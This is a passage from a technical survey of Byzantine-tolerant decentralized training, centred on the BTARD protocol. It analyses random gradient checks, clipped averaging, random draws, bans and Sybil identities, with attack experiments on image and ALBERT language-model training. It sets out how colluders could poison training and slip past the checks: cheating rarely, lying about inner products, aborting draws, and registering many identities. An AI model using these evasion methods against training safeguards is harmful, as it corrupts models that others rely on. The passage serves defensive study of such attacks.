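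The simulated colluders did not know how the server would look for them. Silaghi and colleagues concede that their method, which compares votes, would never detect colluders who cheat only when they hold all three copies of a job, because the votes would be unanimous. The researchers expected such cheating to corrupt around one result in a thousand, which seems too optimistic. If 40 percent of volunteers collude, they receive all three copies of 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, of the jobs and could falsify every one. With 20 percent colluders, the figure is still 0.8 percent.

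Watanabe and colleagues tested check-by-voting against matching false answers in a simulation with 100 volunteers, up to 35 percent of them saboteurs. When 35 percent of the volunteers falsified every job, a server that waited for two matching answers exceeded the project's 5 percent error limit once the saboteurs coordinated more than 40 percent of their false answers. Check-by-voting stayed within the limit at every level of coordination and completed about twice as many jobs. Colluders won some votes but lost others, and after a single loss the server discarded all their answers and recounted the earlier votes. However, these colluders returned their agreed false answer whether or not they had a majority. Colluders who waited for a majority would lose fewer votes, so the result may not hold for them.

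### What changes without a trusted server

Peer gradient checking avoids the problem of recognisable check jobs because validators recompute real gradients that the targets have already committed to. A volunteer computing server could do the same by recomputing a random sample of finished answers, but it would have to supply the computing power itself.

Sabotage detected late is harder to undo in training than in volunteer computing. The jobs in a volunteer computing batch are independent, so the server can discard a saboteur's old answers and have other volunteers redo the jobs. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so to remove an old false gradient completely, the peers would have to go back to the step that used it and repeat everything from there. Sarmenta's low error rates depend on discarding old answers, so they don't carry over directly to training.

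The server could also easily protect the choice of checks by picking them with its own random numbers and keeping them secret. Because the volunteers trusted it, it did not have to prove that the choice was fair, so it needed no commitments or shared random number. It also judged the check jobs itself, so if volunteers couldn't recognise them, a false answer was caught with probability q however many saboteurs worked together. Without the server, the peers have to draw the validators jointly and rely on the validators' reports, and attackers can try to corrupt both the draw and the reports.

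## Random peers recompute gradients: the protocol of 2021

Eduard Gorbunov, Alexander Borzunov, Michael Diskin and Max Ryabinin released BTARD in 2021 and presented it at a machine learning conference the following year. It needs no trusted server because the peers average the gradients, choose validators at random, settle disputes and ban cheaters. In their conference talk, Gorbunov and colleagues described two defences that work together. Limiting each peer's influence protects against large changes to gradients, and randomly recomputing gradients protects against a long series of small changes.

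### One training step

Suppose sixteen peers take part and two of them act as validators at a time. A step runs as follows:

1. Each peer computes a gradient on the batch that its public seed selects. The two validators from the previous draw skip this and recompute their targets' last gradients.
2. Each peer cuts its gradient into parts, one for each peer that takes part in the averaging, and broadcasts a signed hash of every part.
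3. Each peer sends part j to peer j, who compares it with the published hash.
4. Peer j combines the parts it has received using CenteredClip, a form of averaging that limits how far any one contribution can pull the result. It then broadcasts a hash of the result.
5. Peer j sends the result itself to everyone, and they compare it with that hash.
6. The peers run the MPRNG, the commit-reveal protocol described earlier, and obtain a random number r.
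7. They expand r into a random direction z, and each peer broadcasts some numbers that test the results from step 4.
8. They use the combined gradient to update the weights.
9. They draw 2m different peers at random, m of them as validators and m as targets, and give each validator one target.
10. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient and accuses the target if the hashes differ.

With m = 2, there are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 equally likely ways to fill the four places. The draw never picks a peer twice, so no peer checks itself and no two validators check the same target. Each peer has a one-in-eight chance of being a target.

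The weights change before the validators have finished. Catching a cheating peer therefore removes it from training but doesn't undo the effect of its false gradient on the model, and the peers rely on clipping to keep that damage small.

Most of the protection comes from the order of these steps. The table shows what an attacker would gain from changing it.

| Change in the order | What the attacker gains |
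|---|---|
| Peers compute their gradients before the seeds are fixed | A peer can search for a batch whose true gradient does harm, and then pass every check |
| Peers exchange gradient parts before they publish the hashes | Colluders see the honest parts first and can fit their false gradients to them |
| The MPRNG runs before peers publish the gradient hashes | A peer knows whether it is a target before it decides to cheat |
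| The MPRNG runs before peers publish the hashes of the results | A peer that combines parts knows z and can change its result in a way the test misses |
| Peers ban the accused before anyone recomputes the gradient | A colluder can remove any honest peer by accusing it |

Colluders could also learn the honest gradients by recomputing them from the public seeds, but this takes a lot of computing power. In their language-model experiment, Gorbunov and colleagues omitted two attacks that depend on the honest peers' gradients because the attackers would have needed an extra round of averaging at every step, which is hard to do efficiently across many machines.

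### How peers check an average they cannot see

CenteredClip starts from an estimate v and moves it repeatedly:

v ← v + (1/n) × Σᵢ (gᵢ − v) × min{1, τ / ‖gᵢ − v‖}.

Here gᵢ is peer i's part, ‖gᵢ − v‖ is its distance from the estimate, and τ is the clipping limit. A part closer than τ counts in full. A part further away pulls in its own direction, but only with strength τ. The procedure stops when the pulls cancel:

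Σᵢ (gᵢ − x) × min{1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖} = 0,

where x is the final result. Suppose each part is a single number, three honest peers send 1, 2 and 3, an attacker sends 100, and τ is 3. A plain average would be 26.5. CenteredClip gives 3, because the four pulls are then −2, −1, 0 and +3. The honest average is 2, so the attacker has moved the result by 1, and sending a million would have moved it no further.

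The peer that runs CenteredClip on a part may be malicious and return something other than its output. The other peers can't check the equation directly, since each has only its own part and the result. To collect everyone's parts, each peer would have to receive n whole gradients, which is the traffic that all-reduce was meant to avoid.

They therefore check the equation in one random direction. Write Δᵢ for peer i's pull, (gᵢ − x) × min{1, τ / ‖gᵢ − x‖}. Each peer broadcasts a single number,

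sᵢ = ⟨z, Δᵢ⟩,

the inner product of z and its pull, which it gets by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If the pulls sum to zero, so do the numbers sᵢ, whatever z is.

In a small example, four peers send the parts (1, 0), (3, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 2), and the clipping limit is too high to matter. The correct result is (2, 2). With z = (0.6, 0.8), the peers broadcast −2.2, 0.6, 1.6 and 0, which sum to zero. If the malicious peer returns (3, 2) instead, the numbers become −2.8, 0, 1.0 and −0.6. They sum to −2.4, so everyone can see that the result is false.

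If the malicious peer knew z in advance, it could return (6, −1). This differs from the correct result by (4, −3), which is perpendicular to z, so the four peers would broadcast the same numbers as for the correct result. The hash of the result therefore has to come before the random number. If the result is fixed beforehand, the chance that a random z is perpendicular to the error is zero.

That statement assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and CenteredClip stops when it is close enough to the solution, so peers have to accept sums that are slightly off. The test also shrinks errors. In a part with a million entries, the inner product of the error with a random direction of length 1 is typically about a thousandth of the error's length. Small false changes can therefore pass.

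Colluders can also cheat on the test by lying about their own numbers. In the example, an accomplice could add 2.4 to its number to bring the sum back to zero. The peer that combined the parts has the accomplice's part and could expose the lie, but it is colluding too. However, the accomplice's number depends only on its gradient, the published result and z, so an honest validator who recomputes the gradient can also recompute the number. The validator can then expose both the accomplice and the peer it was protecting.

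The same check covers the case where a colluder publishes the hash of an honest gradient but sends a false part to an accomplice, who wouldn't report the mismatch. The accomplice's result would then be inconsistent with the gradients the peers had committed to, and the colluders would have to lie about the inner products to hide it.

As a further safeguard, each peer reports whether a result lies more than a set distance from its own part. If more than half of the peers report this, they repeat the whole calculation for that part. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that with at least 170 active peers, all honest, the chance of a false alarm in a step is at most about three divided by the number of active peers. The safeguard catches only large errors. If seven of sixteen participating peers collude and stay silent, all nine honest peers have to object to trigger a repeat.

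### One random number, three uses

The peers also use r to set the next batch seeds, with peer i's seed being the hash of r joined to its identifier. Nobody can choose a convenient batch, and because the identifiers differ, each peer gets its own batch and can't simply copy another's gradient.

A single MPRNG round in the background supplies both z and the draw. This conflicts with the rule for seeds, since a peer can't start its next batch before it knows r. Taking the seeds from the previous step's random number, or from a list that all peers have from the start, would solve the problem. The formal version of the algorithm assumes such a list.

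The shared round has a more serious weakness. Running it after peers publish their hashes protects the gradients but not the inner products, which peers can compute only once they know z. If z and the draw come from the same number, colluders know who the targets are before they have to lie about the inner products.

The published algorithms imply an attack that the paper does not discuss. In an example with one target per step, peers 5 and 9 collude, and peer 5 returns a false result for the part it combines. Once r is known, whichever colluder is not the target reports a false inner product that makes the sum zero. If peer 5 is the target, its validator finds a correct gradient and correct inner products, and nobody checks peer 9, which lied. The two can do this at every step without being caught, as long as the false result stays close enough to the honest parts that the majority does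 not object. With m targets per step, m + 1 colluders are enough.

In the formal version, the draw comes after the peers have broadcast the inner products, so a peer that broadcasts a false one doesn't know whether an honest validator will check it. Implementing this safely takes a second random number per step. The attacks in the paper's main experiments all falsify gradients, so the results don't show how well either version resists false aggregation.

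### Accusations and mutual bans

A validator may lie about what it found, so an accusation alone is not enough to ban anyone. In Gorbunov and colleagues' ACCUSE procedure, when validator i accuses target j, all the other peers recompute j's gradient from j's seed and the old weights. They compare the resulting hashes, inner products and distances with j's. If anything doesn't match, they ban j and anyone who covered for it; otherwise they ban i. The paper cites the first law of the Code of Hammurabi, which punishes an accuser who cannot prove the charge.

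Each peer reaches its own verdict from the same broadcast messages, so colluders can't outvote the honest peers. Each accusation requires every peer to compute a gradient, but it also removes at least one colluder, so seven colluders can provoke at most seven accusations.

This works only if all honest peers get identical results. If rounding differences between graphics cards lead a validator to accuse an honest target, the other peers will side with whichever of the two has hardware like their own. Some will ban the target and others the validator, and the group will no longer agree on who belongs to it. To repeat a training step exactly, the audit procedure of Donaghy and colleagues replays it on one device, going through the original workers in a fixed order and adding up their gradients in the same sequence as the original run.

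Some violations leave no public evidence. For example, peer 5 might publish a correct hash and then send peer 8 a part that doesn't match it, or send nothing at all. Peer 8 can detect this but can't prove it to the others. It can still invoke ELIMINATE, which bans both the accuser and the accused.

If honest peers use ELIMINATE only against cheats, every use removes at least one colluder and at most one honest peer. This lowers the colluders' share as long as they are a minority. For example, if one of seven colluders among sixteen peers uses it against an honest peer, six colluders remain among fourteen peers, and their share falls from 43.8 to 42.9 percent. A colluder can't remove more than one honest peer this way, because the peers process all complaints in a fixed order and ignore any that involve someone already banned.

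If all seven colluders use ELIMINATE against honest peers, the group is left with two honest peers and no colluders. The rule also assumes that exchanges between honest peers never fail. On home internet connections, a transfer between two honest peers may time out, and the rule would then remove both.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, including Gorbunov, 2023) applies mutual removal to the gradient checks themselves. It covers a broader class of problems, including training two networks against each other. A server draws the 2m peers, and if a validator and its target disagree, both have to leave. Nobody has to repeat the disputed computation, but whenever an honest validator catches a cheater, the group loses that validator too. If honest validators caught seven colluders in turn, two of the nine honest peers would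 remain, whereas all nine would remain under ACCUSE.

Neither ACCUSE nor ELIMINATE helps when a validator approves an accomplice, because both start with a complaint. If peer 5 submits a false gradient and its validator, peer 9, is its accomplice, peer 9 can stay silent and look to everyone else like an honest validator who found nothing wrong. Making validators publish the hashes they compute wouldn't help, because peer 9 could copy the ones peer 5 has already published. Another validator could repeat the check, but this would require another gradient computation, and that validator might be colluding too.

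### Peers who abort the draw

Gorbunov and colleagues say that banning every peer that withholds its string, and restarting the draw without it, eliminates the bias in the MPRNG.

The following calculations, which are not from the paper, suggest that the ban heavily penalizes the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose seven of sixteen peers collude, all seven submit false gradients in the same step, and an honest validator always catches a false gradient. The colluders wait until the honest peers have revealed their strings, so they know the result first.

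With one target per step, the draw exposes a colluder if it picks a colluding target and an honest validator, which happens with probability 7/16 × 9/15, or 26 percent. A colluder can prevent this by withholding its string, but the other peers then ban it, so the group loses one identity to save one. The new draw also has a 26 percent chance of exposing one of the remaining six colluders, so on average the colluders lose more by aborting than by accepting the result.

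With two targets, the draw exposes two colluders at once with probability

(7 × 6 × 9 × 8) / (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) = 6.9 percent.

When two colluders are exposed, aborting reduces their expected losses. One withholds its string and is banned, as it would have been anyway, while the other escapes for now. The new draw exposes an average of about 0.51 colluders among the remaining six, so the expected loss is 1.51 identities instead of 2. If the colluders abort whenever this helps, their average loss per step falls by 6 to 7 percent, from 0.525 identities to about 0.49.

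The advantage is about the same in a larger group. Gorbunov and colleagues also ran their protocol on 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, with four validators per step. If all 31 cheat at once, the draw exposes 1.01 of them on average, and well-timed aborts reduce this to about 0.94. An abort helps the colluders most when the draw exposes three or four of them, which happens in about 5 percent of draws.

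Two details of the protocol can make aborting cheaper:

- ACCUSE also bans anyone who covered for the target. If the target lied to protect a false result, a single check may expose two colluders, and aborting can pay even with one target per step.
- In the formal version, a ban that follows a failed check takes effect one step late. A colluder that already knows it will be banned can take part in one more draw and abort it at no extra cost. The other peers could prevent this by excluding accused peers from the draw until they have settled the accusation.

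The ban can also remove honest peers. Choi, Manoj and Bonneau point out in *SoK: Distributed Randomness Beacons*, a survey of protocols for producing public random values, that nobody can tell a participant who withholds a value from one who has gone offline. They warn that if the rules punish both, attackers may try to stop their victims from publishing. In BTARD, an attacker who can cut two honest peers' connections during the reveal would reduce nine honest peers to seven. The seven colluders would then no longer be a minority, and they wouldn't have lost any identities.

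Choi and colleagues also note that a penalty deters manipulation only if it exceeds the gain from manipulating. In BTARD the penalty is the loss of an identity, so its size depends on how hard it is to get a new one.

### What the protocol costs

The MPRNG requires each peer to broadcast only three short values: its commitment, its random string and its salt. The other broadcasts add more traffic because each peer publishes a hash and an inner product for every part of its gradient. The total data per peer per step is O(d + n²), where d is the number of entries in the gradient. The d term comes from ordinary butterfly all-reduce, and the n² term comes from the checks.

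For large models and moderate groups, the second term is small. A gradient with a billion 32-bit entries takes up 4 gigabytes. With 1,000 peers, each peer receives a million 32-byte gradient hashes, or 32 megabytes. With 10,000 peers, the hashes alone would take up 3.2 gigabytes, nearly as much as the gradient. Each peer also has to relay other peers' broadcasts. To keep this traffic from growing even faster, Gorbunov and colleagues use a gossip protocol in which a peer passes each message to a small, fixed number of neighbours.

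Over the internet, synchronization can take longer than sending the data, because every peer may have to wait for the slowest one. Gorbunov and colleagues merge the synchronization points into two per step, one just before the peers combine their gradients and one in the background for the checks. Accusations require an additional one. The second regular point depends on the shared MPRNG round, so closing the gap in the inner-product test would probably require another wait, which could also happen in the background.

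Validators use m/n of the group's computing power, or an eighth with two validators among sixteen peers. For comparison, *SENTINEL* (2026), which proposes a different kind of check for models whose layers are split among peers, notes that checking everything would occupy 160 of 320 machines.

Clipping adds little time. In the language-model experiment, a full training step took 28.6 seconds on average. CenteredClip took between 0.36 and 0.94 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on how many rounds it needed, and less than a tenth of a second on a graphics card. Attacks temporarily doubled or tripled the number of rounds. Generating the random direction z took about 0.03 seconds.

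## How the chance of catching a poisoner falls as colluders hold validator slots

BTARD catches a cheat only if the draw picks it as a target and also gives it an honest validator.

Suppose there are n peers, b of them colluders, and m validators per step. The draw makes a given colluder a target with probability m/n. Its validator is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 peers, and n − b of those are honest. The catch probability is therefore

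p = (m/n) × (n − b)/(n − 1).

In a large group this is about m(1 − δ)/n, where δ = b/n is the colluders' share.

With seven colluders among sixteen peers and one validator, p is 1/16 × 9/15, or 0.0375. A colluder then sends an average of 1/p, or about 27, false gradients, including the one that exposes it. If every validator were honest, the average would be 16. The table gives other cases, assuming nobody leaves the group.

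| Peers | Colluders | Validators per step | p | False gradients per colluder (1/p) | Chance that 50 false gradients all escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 (6%) | 1 | 0.063 | 16 | 4% |
| 16 | 3 (19%) | 1 | 0.054 | 18 | 6% |
| 16 | 5 (31%) | 1 | 0.046 | 22 | 10% |
| 16 | 7 (44%) | 1 | 0.038 | 27 | 15% |
| 16 | 7 (44%) | 2 | 0.075 | 13 | 2% |
| 64 | 31 (48%) | 4 | 0.033 | 31 | 19% |

As long as the colluders are a minority, they can't quite double the number of false gradients each of them gets through, because more than half of the possible validators are honest. If they made up 90 percent of a large group, the number would rise tenfold.

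The honest peers can make up for the lost checks by adding validators. Against seven colluders among sixteen, five validators every three steps give the same p as one honest validator per step. But the draw needs 2m different peers, so at most half the group can check the other half. With seven colluders, this limits p to 0.3, so seven in ten false gradients still go undetected.

The number of validators also has to grow with the group, since p is proportional to m/n. Tupitsa and colleagues analyzed a similar scheme, and in one version of it the error term for malicious peers contains the factor n/m, so extra peers don't speed up training.

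### Cheating rarely

If a colluder cheats in one step out of ten instead of every step, the average time until an honest validator exposes it rises from 27 steps to 267, but the average number of false gradients it submits stays at 27. Each false gradient carries the same 0.0375 risk however long the colluder waits between them, because every draw is independent of the earlier ones and the colluder has to commit to its gradient before the draw.

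A colluder that rarely cheats may still finish the run without being caught. If it sends one false gradient every 1,000 steps in a run of 25,000, there is a 38 percent chance that no honest validator checks any of the 25. A single false gradient escapes detection 96 percent of the time. Even if all seven colluders cheat in the same step, they all escape detection 74 percent of the time. Without a fine large enough to offset these odds, random checks do little to deter a peer that wants to cheat only once.

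An earlier design had the same limit. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019), a trusted server checks for false gradients only in randomly chosen steps. It almost surely identifies every worker that keeps cheating, but only eventually. The paper argues that a worker that stops cheating does no harm, because training reaches the right answer from any starting point. This argument is fair for problems with a single best solution but weaker for neural networks, which can end up with many different sets of weights. It also doesn't apply to a false gradient in the last step of a run, since no honest steps follow.

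### Several colluders at once

Each time the peers ban a colluder, p rises for the others, because honest peers make up more of the remaining group. Suppose all seven colluders cheat in every step, there is one validator, and the peers ban an exposed colluder at once. The chance of exposure per draw starts at 26 percent, as calculated earlier, so the first ban takes 3.8 steps on average. The last colluder faces nine honest peers and lasts another ten steps on average. The seven average waiting times add up to about 37 steps.

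During those 37 steps, the colluders send about 124 false gradients, or 18 each. If they took turns instead, each starting only after the peers had banned the one before, they would send about the same number over about 124 steps. Changing the timing of the attack doesn't change the average number of false gradients they send.

### What the convergence proofs cover

A limited number of false gradients can do only limited damage if each one can move the model only so far. Gorbunov and colleagues use this to prove how many steps training needs. For losses like those of neural networks, which may have many separate low points, the number of steps is at most of the order

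LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + nδσ²/(mε²).

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε is the target accuracy, measured by how close to zero the true gradient must get.
- L limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move.
- Δ₀ is the gap between the starting loss and a lower limit on the loss.
- σ² measures the random noise in each peer's gradient.

The first two terms match the best known rate for parallel training without attackers, and collusion adds the third. There are b colluders, each sends about n/m false gradients before the peers ban it, and each false gradient shifts the average by a squared distance of about σ²/n. Multiplying these three quantities gives the third term, bσ²/m, which equals nδσ²/m.

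This term matters less as the accuracy target gets stricter. Halving ε multiplies the second term by sixteen but the third only by four, so for a small enough ε the attackers hardly affect the total. The bans make this possible. Gorbunov and colleagues compare this with the original CenteredClip method, which has a trusted server but no checks. In that method, the collusion term grows as fast as the noise term, so a stricter target doesn't make collusion less important.

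The bound assumes that every honest peer knows how many colluders attack in each step and sets the clipping limit accordingly. Gorbunov and colleagues call this unrealistic and also prove a version without it. In that version, the peers take a plain average and rely on the safeguard that repeats a calculation when most peers find the result too far from their own gradients. One attacker can then shift the whole average by a squared distance of about σ², and the collusion term becomes n times larger.

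Language models need a different proof because their gradients occasionally take extreme values, which violate the earlier proof's assumptions about noise. In the variant for such problems, each peer also clips its own gradient before sending it. Gorbunov and colleagues prove a bound for this variant only for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. In that bound, the collusion term grows at the same rate as the rest when ε shrinks, so collusion multiplies the training time by a factor that a stricter target doesn't reduce.

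The proofs contain a small error in the catch probability. They use the chain

pₖ ≥ m(1 − δₖ)/nₖ ≥ m/n,

where nₖ and δₖ are the number of peers and the colluders' share at step k. At the start of a run, nₖ is n and δₖ is δ, so the second inequality would require m(1 − δ)/n to be at least m/n. This is false if there are any colluders. With one validator and seven colluders among sixteen peers, it becomes true only after the peers have banned four of the seven.

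The argument still works if we replace m/n with m(1 − δ)/n. The limit on the number of false gradients rises by a factor of 1/(1 − δ), which is less than two when colluders are a minority. The bounds are stated only up to constant factors, so their form doesn't change.

A more serious limitation is that the main theorems require b ≤ 0.1(n − m), so at most about a tenth of the peers can be colluders. This limit comes from the analysis of CenteredClip, in which each round of clipping multiplies part of the error bound by 9.7δ, where δ is the colluders' share. When δ is above about 10 percent, this factor exceeds 1 and the bound grows instead of shrinking. The variant for language models allows b up to 0.15(n − m).

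With 16 peers and one validator, the theorems cover one colluder, or two in the language-model variant. With 64 peers and four validators, that variant covers nine. Gorbunov and colleagues tested seven colluders among 16 peers and 31 among 64. Their method may well work at those shares, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments. Even within the range the theorems cover, one of the constants is above 4,000, so the theorems describe how training time scales but don't predict how long a real run would take.

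### Several validators for one target

One defense against collusion is to give each target several validators, in the hope that at least one is honest. In a large group where a fraction δ are colluders, the chance that k validators include an honest one is 1 − δᵏ. With 44 percent colluders, this chance is 56 percent for one validator, 81 percent for two and 92 percent for three.

But those extra validators could have checked other targets. If the group can afford V checks per step, it can give k validators to each of V/k targets, and the catch probability is about

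(V/n) × (1 − δᵏ)/k.

The last factor equals (1 − δ) times the average of 1, δ, δ², …, δᵏ⁻¹. That average is 1 when k is 1 and falls as k grows, so one validator per target catches the most cheats.

This holds as long as one honest report is enough to catch a poisoner. One is enough in BTARD because ACCUSE has every peer recompute the disputed gradient, so colluding validators can't cancel an honest validator's report. The numbers would be very different if the validators decided by majority vote. The table assumes sixteen peers, seven colluders and six checks per step.

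| Validators per target | Targets per step | Chance that at least one validator is honest | p if one honest report is enough | p if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 60% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3 | 86% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2 | 96% | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The percentages are slightly higher than in a large group because the target itself takes up one of the seven colluders.

### When the validators have to vote

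If honest peers' graphics cards round differently, the peers may disagree even after ACCUSE. If the validators settle such cases by vote instead, most of them must be honest.

Voting also makes it possible for colluders to get an honest peer banned. When three validators vote on an honest target in the sixteen-peer example, at least two are colluders 45 percent of the time, which is enough to ban the target. Under ACCUSE, colluders who tried this would be banned themselves.

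In *Biscotti*, Shayan, Fung and colleagues calculated how large a committee must be to make such majorities rare. Biscotti is a system for joint training in which peers keep their data private, so validators can't recompute the updates. Instead, each committee member compares the submitted updates with one another, rejects those that lie far from their neighbours, and signs the rest. An update counts only if a majority of the committee signs it. Peers earn stake, a kind of reputation, by contributing to training, and a peer's chance of joining the committee is proportional to its stake.

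If colluders hold a share s of the stake, the probability that they have a majority on a committee of k is at most

Σ C(k, i) sⁱ (1 − s)ᵏ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs over every i greater than k/2, and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of k. Shayan and colleagues wanted this to be below 1 percent, because their experiments lasted 100 rounds. With s = 0.3, the smallest committee that meets the target has 26 members.

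A 1 percent chance per round is a weak guarantee for a whole run. With 26 members, the formula gives 0.94 percent per round. Over 100 rounds, colluders would control about one committee on average, and the chance that they control at least one is about 61 percent. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the formula lets one peer fill several seats. Reducing the chance over the whole run to 1 percent would take about 75 members. The required size rises steeply with the colluders' share. At 44 percent, even the target of 1 percent per round takes more than 300 members.

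These figures show the value of a provable report. With 30 percent colluders, a single validator has a 70 percent chance of being honest. If 26 validators each had to recompute the same gradient and vote, the group could check only one twenty-sixth as many targets with the same computing power and would catch about one-eighteenth as many false gradients. Biscotti avoids this extra computation because its committee compares updates instead of recomputing them, but such comparisons can miss a false update that looks ordinary.

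Shayan and colleagues tested committees of two sizes on recognizing handwritten digits. Thirty percent of the peers trained on data that labelled every 1 as a 7. With 100 peers and a committee of three, the malicious peers often held a majority and approved one another's updates. By the formula, they would hold a majority in about 22 percent of rounds at first. Training still succeeded but took more rounds than a run without attackers. Over the run, the honest peers' share of the stake grew from 70 to 87 percent, which made malicious majorities rarer.

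With 200 peers and 26 committee members, training took the same number of rounds as without attackers. The larger committee probably explains most of the improvement, although the number of peers changed too. In a separate timing test with 100 peers, increasing the committee from 3 to 26 members raised the average time per round from 37 to 59 seconds.

The malicious peers in these tests attacked in every round. In Biscotti, the previous block of the shared record determines the committee, so everyone knows its members before submitting updates. Colluders could therefore behave honestly until they hold a majority and send false updates only then. They would hold a majority in about 22 of 100 rounds with a committee of three, and in about one with a committee of 26. In BTARD, colluders can't do this because they have to commit to their gradients before the validators are drawn.

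### Attacks on an image classifier

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) reports that there was still comparatively little research on Byzantine-tolerant training without a central server. It adds that the existing methods have surprisingly little overhead but don't extend to models split among peers. The main evidence on random checks by peers is still the experiments that Gorbunov and colleagues ran on BTARD.

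Most of them used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Sixteen peers trained an image classifier for 25,000 steps, and seven of them were malicious. The seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together in every step until the peers had banned them all. Gorbunov and colleagues ran each test five times, with these attacks:

- **Sign flipping:** each attacker reverses its gradient and multiplies it by 1,000.
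- **Random direction:** all attackers send a huge vector in the same random direction.
- **Label flipping:** attackers compute their gradients from wrong labels.
- **Delayed gradient:** attackers send gradients from 1,000 steps earlier.
- **Inner product manipulation:** attackers send the honest peers' average gradient, reversed and scaled down.
- **"A Little Is Enough":** attackers coordinate a shift that stays within the normal spread of honest gradients.

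With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which took two validators to defeat reliably. Clipping limits outliers, but this attack's false gradients are not outliers. Strong clipping also helps the attack because it makes the result behave more like a median, which the attack was designed to shift. The validators' checks don't depend on how unusual a gradient looks, and adding a second validator doubles p from 0.0375 to 0.075.

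Three methods that used a trusted server but no checks failed against most of the attacks. One was the original CenteredClip, so the bans seem to account for much of BTARD's success. Without attackers, BTARD's final accuracy was close to that of ordinary averaging, 0.6 percentage points lower with strong clipping and 0.1 points higher with weak clipping.

Gorbunov and colleagues then varied the attack. When the seven attackers waited until step 10,000, strong clipping and two validators were again enough. When they attacked only once every ten steps, each attack lasted ten times as long but did less damage at its peak, and one validator was enough at either clipping strength. This fits the calculation above, in which cheating less often delays detection but doesn't increase the number of false gradients, and suggests that the honest steps between attacks can undo much of the damage. With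 three attackers among the sixteen peers, one validator was enough at either clipping strength, and all the attacks did much less damage.

### Attacks on a language model

The other experiments trained ALBERT-large, a compact language model, on text from Wikipedia. With sixteen machines, seven of them malicious, and one validator, some attacks raised the model's error considerably, but the model recovered in much less time than retraining it from scratch to the same point would have taken. These tests did not include "A Little Is Enough", the one attack that had required a second validator on the image task.

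The largest test used 64 machines, 31 of them (48 percent) malicious, and four validators per step. Because of the cost, Gorbunov and colleagues tested only two attacks, once each. The random-direction attack began at step 1,000 and the sign-flipping attack at step 5,000. The peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and after about 150 steps the model had caught up with a run without attackers. This is encouraging with so many attackers, but one run of each attack can't show how often recovery might fail.

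### Bans took longer than expected

The formula for p also gives the expected time to ban every attacker, assuming that the peers draw validators after every step, an honest validator recognises every false gradient, and the peers ban each cheat immediately. That time is about 37 steps for seven attackers among sixteen peers with one validator, and about 51 steps for 31 attackers among 64 peers with four validators.

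In the image experiments, the bans were usually complete within 150 steps. This upper limit is consistent with an average of 37 steps, but it is surprisingly loose, since under these assumptions only about one run in a thousand would last longer than 100 steps. The discrepancy is clearer with 64 machines, where both runs took two to three times the expected 51 steps.

The reason for the delay is unclear. A ban that takes effect one step late would add far too little to explain it. The software may have checked gradients less often than the published algorithm does. Gorbunov and colleagues write in one place that the protocol chooses validators "periodically" and in another that it does so after every step. Choosing validators every two or three steps would roughly account for the delay, but each attacker would then have gotten two to three times as many false gradients into the model as the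 formula predicts.

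## Stopping one attacker from posing as many peers, 2002–2025

BTARD picks its validators from a list of public keys, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like. An attacker with one computer can therefore join as fifty peers. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) named this attack and showed that an open network has almost no way to rule it out.

He distinguished entities, meaning the actual machines or their owners, from the identities they present. To find out whether an unfamiliar identity belongs to a new entity, a computer can ask an authority it trusts, test the identity itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for the new one.

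A system that identifies peers by their internet addresses implicitly relies on the organizations that allocate those addresses, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change elsewhere could remove the protection. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses an explicit authority, a registry that decides who may take part, and its system discards updates from everyone else. A training run open to anonymous volunteers has nobody to keep such a registry.

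### Testing resources instead of names

Without an authority, two identities can prove that they are distinct only by doing something together that a single entity could not. Douceur described tests of communication, storage and computation. The tester can accept only replies that arrive within a short time, ask each identity to store a large amount of incompressible data, or give each identity a puzzle. In his puzzle, the tester sends a large random number y, and the identity must find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in a given number of zero bits. With twenty zero bits, finding an answer takes about a million attempts, and the tester can check it with a single hash.

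Four short proofs show the limits of such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old laptop, a machine fifty times as fast can pass as fifty peers.
- If the tests don't take place at the same time, one machine can present any number of identities, because it can finish one puzzle and then start the next.
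- If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls q identities can bring in as many more as it likes.
- If honest participants test newcomers at different times, one ordinary machine can show a different identity to each group of q participants. With twelve honest participants and three vouchers per newcomer, it ends up with four identities.

An open system could keep out false identities only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested every identity at the same time, and each new identity needed more participants to vouch for it than there were faulty participants. Douceur thought no large system could meet these conditions. But his first proof leaves room for the weaker goal of making an attacker's influence depend on its hardware instead of the number of keys it generates.

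### Cheap identities in a random draw

If nine honest volunteers train with an attacker who can register any number of identities, the attacker chooses the colluders' share δ. The table shows how δ affects the catch probability p with one validator per step.

| Attacker's identities | Share of all peers (δ) | p | False gradients per identity (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 44% | 0.038 | 27 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.029 | 34 |
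| 27 | 75% | 0.0071 | 140 |
| 91 | 91% | 0.0009 | 1,100 |

Adding identities makes each one less likely to be picked, but it also makes the validator more likely to be an accomplice. Drawing more validators helps little because most of the additional ones also belong to the attacker. With 91 false identities and six validators, p is still only 0.0055.

An attacker with that many identities hardly needs to avoid the checks. CenteredClip limits each peer's influence, so 91 peers who agree outweigh the other nine and steer the result from the first step. The safeguard repeats a suspicious calculation only if more than half of the peers object, and the volunteers are too few. Banning peers who abort the draw no longer deters anyone.

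### Banned volunteers who come back

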